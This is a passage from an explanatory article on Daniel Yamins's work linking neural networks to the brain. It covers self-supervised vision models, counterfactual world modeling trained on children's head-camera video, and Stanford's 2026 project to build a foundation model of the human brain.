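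Suppose a neuron responds only to feature 1, with a true weight of 1, but the fitted weights w are 1 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2. If feature 2 barely changes from photograph to photograph, the predictions will still be excellent. But a step of length 1 in the direction of w changes feature 1 by about 0.32 and feature 2 by about 0.95. The model then predicts that the neuron's response will rise by about 3.16, when the actual rise is about 0.32.

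This also explains why some models in the group's wider study that fail to drive neurons can still predict which images made by other models will succeed. Those images stay closer to natural ones, where the faulty weights matter less. So when a model fails to control neurons, the fault may lie in the fitted map rather than in the network's features. Either way, a high score on a 2014-style test can't establish that a model's tuning matches the neuron's.

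### Prediction and explanation

Some neuroscientists doubt that prediction amounts to explanation, since the model may be another network that nobody fully understands. The question is still open. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated it in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, along with whether explaining the brain requires a model of the body. Their debate mostly concerned a newer kind of model, trained directly on brain recordings.

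Yamins had already answered the objection with Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, in a two-part article, *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, which they circulated in 2021 and published in 2024. In the first part, they defend abstraction, arguing that a model can describe a mechanism without reproducing every biological detail, provided that its parts correspond to parts of the brain at a suitable level of description. Neurons don't match one for one between two monkeys either, so Cao and Yamins would map a model to a brain by the same principles researchers use to map one animal's brain to another's.

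The second part introduces the contravariance principle, under which the set of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. Two systems that perform a very hard task therefore probably share a good deal, even though two that perform an easy one may not. The principle makes a network intelligible by connecting its internal features to the task that required them, which a list of its weights doesn't do. It also suggests setting a harder task when many models tie. The Harvard comparison fits this advice, because the version of the network that met the extra demand of resisting deceptive changes controlled neurons better.

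The decline in neural fit among the most accurate image classifiers is harder to reconcile with the principle. Cao and Yamins could reply that labelling photographs is a poor stand-in for the tasks that shaped the visual system. That is plausible, but they would need to say in advance which tasks count, or any result could be made to fit the principle.

Yamins does not go as far as saying that networks and brains perform similar computations. He also told Weiler that the goal-driven method is limited because, although it yields a theory of why a brain area is the way it is, no step in building the network optimises its fit to the brain. He said that he and his colleagues hadn't trained networks on brain recordings from the beginning because they had far too little data.

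## What has his Stanford laboratory done since 2016?

The networks that Yamins and others first matched to the visual system needed human-made labels, which children don't get. Much of his Stanford laboratory's work has been an attempt to remove this difference by using networks that learn from raw images and video.

### Learning without labels

In *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (2021), Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues trained networks with several kinds of self-supervised learning and compared them with recordings from the ventral visual stream. The best ones predicted neural responses about as well as networks trained with labels. Labels had been the least realistic part of the goal-driven approach, so this result made the approach more plausible as an account of how a brain develops.

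Zhuang became a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, according to the Stanford NeuroAILab. So did Aran Nayebi, who had applied self-supervised models to the visual cortex of mice. Nayebi was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University by 2025, according to The Transmitter (2025). Two other former members, Daniel Bear and Eshed Margalit, joined the biotechnology company Noetik.

Children also choose much of what they see. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Nick Haber, Damian Mrowca and colleagues built a software agent that does this in a simulated room. One of its networks predicts what each action will do to the scene, and another predicts how large the first network's errors will be. The agent picks actions where it expects large errors, much as a child plays with whatever is still surprising. It first learned how its own movements change the view.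 Once it could predict those changes, it turned to the objects in the room, without any reward for doing so.

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. In 2020, Kim, Sano and colleagues in Yamins's group therefore rewarded an agent for improving its predictions instead.

Physion, released by Bear, Wang and colleagues in 2021, tests how much networks learn about physics by watching. People and models watch the start of a simulated scene, in which objects may fall, roll or collide, and predict whether one object will touch another. Models that worked from images did much worse than both people and models given the exact physical state of the scene, which suggests that the main difficulty is extracting the objects from the image.

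*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that self-supervised networks still had as models of a child. They learned well from curated photographs but much less well from video filmed by cameras on children's heads, perhaps because such video is blurry, repetitive and full of half-hidden objects. Researchers also still needed labelled examples to train an extra component for each task, such as outlining objects.

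### Predicting the next frame

The laboratory addresses both problems with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, including under hypothetical actions. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) were inspired by language models, which need no extra component for each task because a user can describe the task in a prompt. They argue that this works because a few words carry a lot of information. The word "rhino" sharply narrows the text likely to follow it, while a small patch of an image reveals little about the rest. So they looked for a training method that would make a few patches more informative.

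Their method relies on the fact that over a fraction of a second, most things in a video keep their appearance and only a few objects move. The network receives all of one frame and a small, random part of the next, and it has to fill in what is missing. Bear and colleagues revealed about 1% of the second frame. In the 2026 version, Aw and colleagues reveal 10%. They divide each frame into 1,024 square patches, so the network receives about 100 patches from a moment between 150 and 450 milliseconds later. Training minimises the average squared error

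L = ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m)‖²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m is the set of visible patches from the second, and Ψ (psi) is the network.

The first frame already shows what almost everything looks like, so the extra patches mainly supply information about movement. Bear and colleagues illustrate this with a video of a horse and rider, filmed by a turning camera. With one patch of the later frame, the network gets the camera's movement right. With a second, it also places the horse and rider correctly, and further patches add details such as the positions of the legs.

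Researchers can then move a patch themselves and look at the consequences. Suppose they want the outline of a mug in a photograph of a table:

1. They give the network the photograph as the first frame.
2. For the second frame, they supply one patch from the mug, placed 16 pixels to the right of its true position.
3. The network fills in the rest. In its training videos the parts of an object usually moved together, so it produces a picture in which the whole mug has shifted and the table has not.
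4. The researchers compare this with the prediction for an unmoved patch and measure how far each pixel has travelled. The handle might have moved 15 pixels, the rim 14 and the table 1.
5. They keep all the pixels that moved more than, say, 8. Those pixels are the mug.

The network has only predicted the result of a hypothetical movement, or counterfactual. Nobody ever gave it an outlined object or the word "mug".

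Researchers can also follow a point in a real video by adding a small mark to the first frame and finding where the mark ends up in the predicted second frame. They estimate depth by treating the views from two side-by-side cameras as the two frames, because near objects shift more between the views than distant ones.

Bear and colleagues also describe this using calculus. A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. In this sense, motion is a derivative of the network's prediction, and an object's outline is a derivative of the motion, so each quantity can build on the previous one. In 2024, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues used the method on the Physion test and reported the best results up to that time.

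### Training on what a child sees

In April 2026 Aw and colleagues published the Zero-shot World Model, which they built to test whether this method can learn from a child's experience. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without training examples for it. The videos come from BabyView, a collection recorded with cameras worn on young children's heads. Yamins helped create it with the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank and others.

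The main model learned from 868 hours of video, or roughly three months of waking life, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. A second model learned from 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age, or about 13 days at ten waking hours a day.

| Ability | Test | Result for the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Following motion | Track points between two video frames | Competitive with specialised trackers on real video, slightly behind them on synthetic video |
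| Judging depth | Choose the farther of two points | More than 90% correct |
| Finding objects | Outline whole objects in photographs | About level with Mask2Former, slightly behind SAM 2 |
| Simple physics | Predict what happens when a hand moves an object | Near 100% in almost all of five categories |

The model came close to the specialised systems in this comparison, which is a good result because those systems learned from labels, in many cases from very large collections. The single-child model did about as well as the main one on most tasks, as did versions that went through the child's videos only once, in order of age, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. Learning in this order is a demanding test because networks that learn things in sequence tend to forget the earlier ones.

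Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. On the depth test, the model beat the general-purpose models Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but those date from 2023 and 2024, so the result does not show how current models would do. The model also did about as well as two systems that estimate depth from a single image, but it used two views, which contain more information about depth. In the physics test, a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, so it need not be accurate in detail. Aw and colleagues did not test people on any of these tasks. They expected people to score close to 100% and used the specialised systems as the standard instead.

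The researchers found that the model's success depends on both its training and the use of moved patches to pose what-if questions. Hiding equal shares of the two frames during training made the results substantially worse, even when the network received the same total amount of information. Movement information then spreads over many patches, so changing one of them has little effect. Performance also fell on every task they compared when they kept the original network but replaced the what-if questions with a simple search for matching features.

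Researchers wrote the what-if procedures rather than having the model learn them, and Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built equivalent circuits into the brain. This is a middle position in an old debate about how much babies know at birth. On their view, the learning machinery and a few compact procedures are innate, while knowledge of how objects look and move comes from experience. The model proves that this combination can work and challenges the idea that children's experience is too poor to learn from, but it isn't evidence that children's brains contain such circuits.

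The Zero-shot World Model's early layers correspond best to early visual areas and its deeper layers to later ones, in both human brain scans and recordings from macaques. Aw and colleagues also measured how much a model's ability to predict responses in higher visual areas falls when it is trained on children's videos instead of its usual data. The drop was 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, another self-supervised video model, and 2.1% and 1.5% for the two sizes of the Zero-shot World Model.

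The order in which the abilities appeared is harder to interpret. Depth judgement reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of the training, simple physics after 8.7%, motion after 17.4% and object outlines after 69.8%. But the model calculates depth from motion, so depth judgement probably seems to mature first more because of the tests than because of development. Choosing the farther of two points is easier than tracking a point precisely. Aw and colleagues also warn about this, and say that a proper comparison would need matched tests for children and models.

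The model handles only two frames at a time, so it has no memory and can't show object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. The researchers made only a preliminary check of whether it takes an object's weight into account. It can't predict far ahead because it averages possible futures into a blur. It also doesn't learn the names of things, which children pick up from the speech around them.

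### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On November 2, 2026, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project to build a foundation model of the human brain, meaning a large network trained directly on brain recordings to predict responses to new inputs and tasks. The institute names Yamins and the psychologist Russell Poldrack as two of the project's leaders. The project uses Counterfactual World Modeling, a modelling method from Yamins's laboratory.

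The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That averages about 140 hours per person. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are the main donors, and Clara Wu Tsai also gave money. Stanford has not disclosed the amounts.

There will be ten rounds of experiments, or campaigns, each adding another area of mental life to the model. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. They will do this in two kinds of scanner, one after the other:

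- 7-tesla MRI uses a very strong magnet to measure changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity to within about a millimetre, but blood responds slowly, so the timing is poor.
- OPM-MEG is a wearable helmet whose sensors detect the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It follows activity by the millisecond but is much less precise about location.

The project's most ambitious claim, which the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis", is that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, might be more detailed than either recording alone and rival what electrodes inside the brain could provide. This is far from certain, because many patterns of activity in individual neurons could produce the same scan, and a flexible network might learn the wrong one. The Stanford team plans to test its model on conditions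 left out of the training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. To confirm the extra detail, it would also need to compare the model with recordings from inside the brain.

The institute has promised to share the data, models, code and experimental designs with researchers worldwide, though access to some of the data may be controlled. Recruitment had not begun by November 11. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for approval from the university's ethics board.

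### From theory to brain data

Yamins made the case for such a project in his 2025 interview with Weiler. He argued that a network trained on brain recordings should match the brain more closely than a goal-driven model does, but would lack the theory that a task supplies. He described the change as going "from a theoretical science to an empirical science".

Andreas Tolias, another Stanford researcher, and his colleagues had already built a smaller example. They recorded from the visual cortex of mice watching action films and trained a network that could predict the neurons' responses to new videos. The human project has to rely on indirect measurements of much larger groups of neurons.

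Yamins's main aim is medical. Researchers could use a digital brain to try many possible tests for ADHD, epilepsy or depression before giving any to patients, or to predict the effects of a psychiatric drug. His most specific example is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a device sends magnetic pulses into the brain to treat depression that has not responded to drugs. Doctors don't know exactly where to aim the pulses, and a good simulation could help them find the target that works best with the least disruption. He told Chan that the question is where to perturb a diseased brain so that it moves to a healthy state.

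Yamins said the model would be an imperfect copy, capturing what people's brains have in common but not any individual's memories or personality. It would cover the things that "seem easy about being human", such as understanding speech, reaching for a bottle or remembering something just heard. He did not expect it to make major life decisions or act as a therapist. He hoped that within five to ten years many laboratories would contribute data to shared models, somewhat as particle physicists work together at CERN. He did not discuss AI safety, alignment or governance in the interview, and it is unclear whether he has taken a public position on them.

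The Transmitter reported on November 11 that Meta and Neuralink, like Stanford, have released or begun building foundation models of the brain in 2026, and that the teams together are spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. *Why neural foundation models work and what they might and might not*, also in The Transmitter, gives one reason for optimism. Groups of neurons show collective patterns of activity that are similar from one individual to another, so a network can learn them from many people's combined data. The patterns are often similar across related tasks too, but neuroscientists can't tell in advance when they will be, which is a real risk for a project that aims to join ten campaigns into one model.

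In November, Brunton and Mineault debated whether such a model would explain anything. Two Brown University researchers had raised a similar concern in January. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), they expect this kind of AI to transform neuroscience, but only if scientists better understand how the models work internally.

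This objection matters less for Yamins's medical aims, because a doctor deciding where to aim a magnetic pulse needs a correct prediction more than a theory. But the doctor needs to predict how the brain will respond to an intervention, and the Harvard experiments on monkeys showed that predicting ordinary activity well doesn't guarantee this. The first Stanford campaign will record people watching, listening and talking, without drugs or stimulation, so it can't settle whether the model would correctly predict the effects of treatments.
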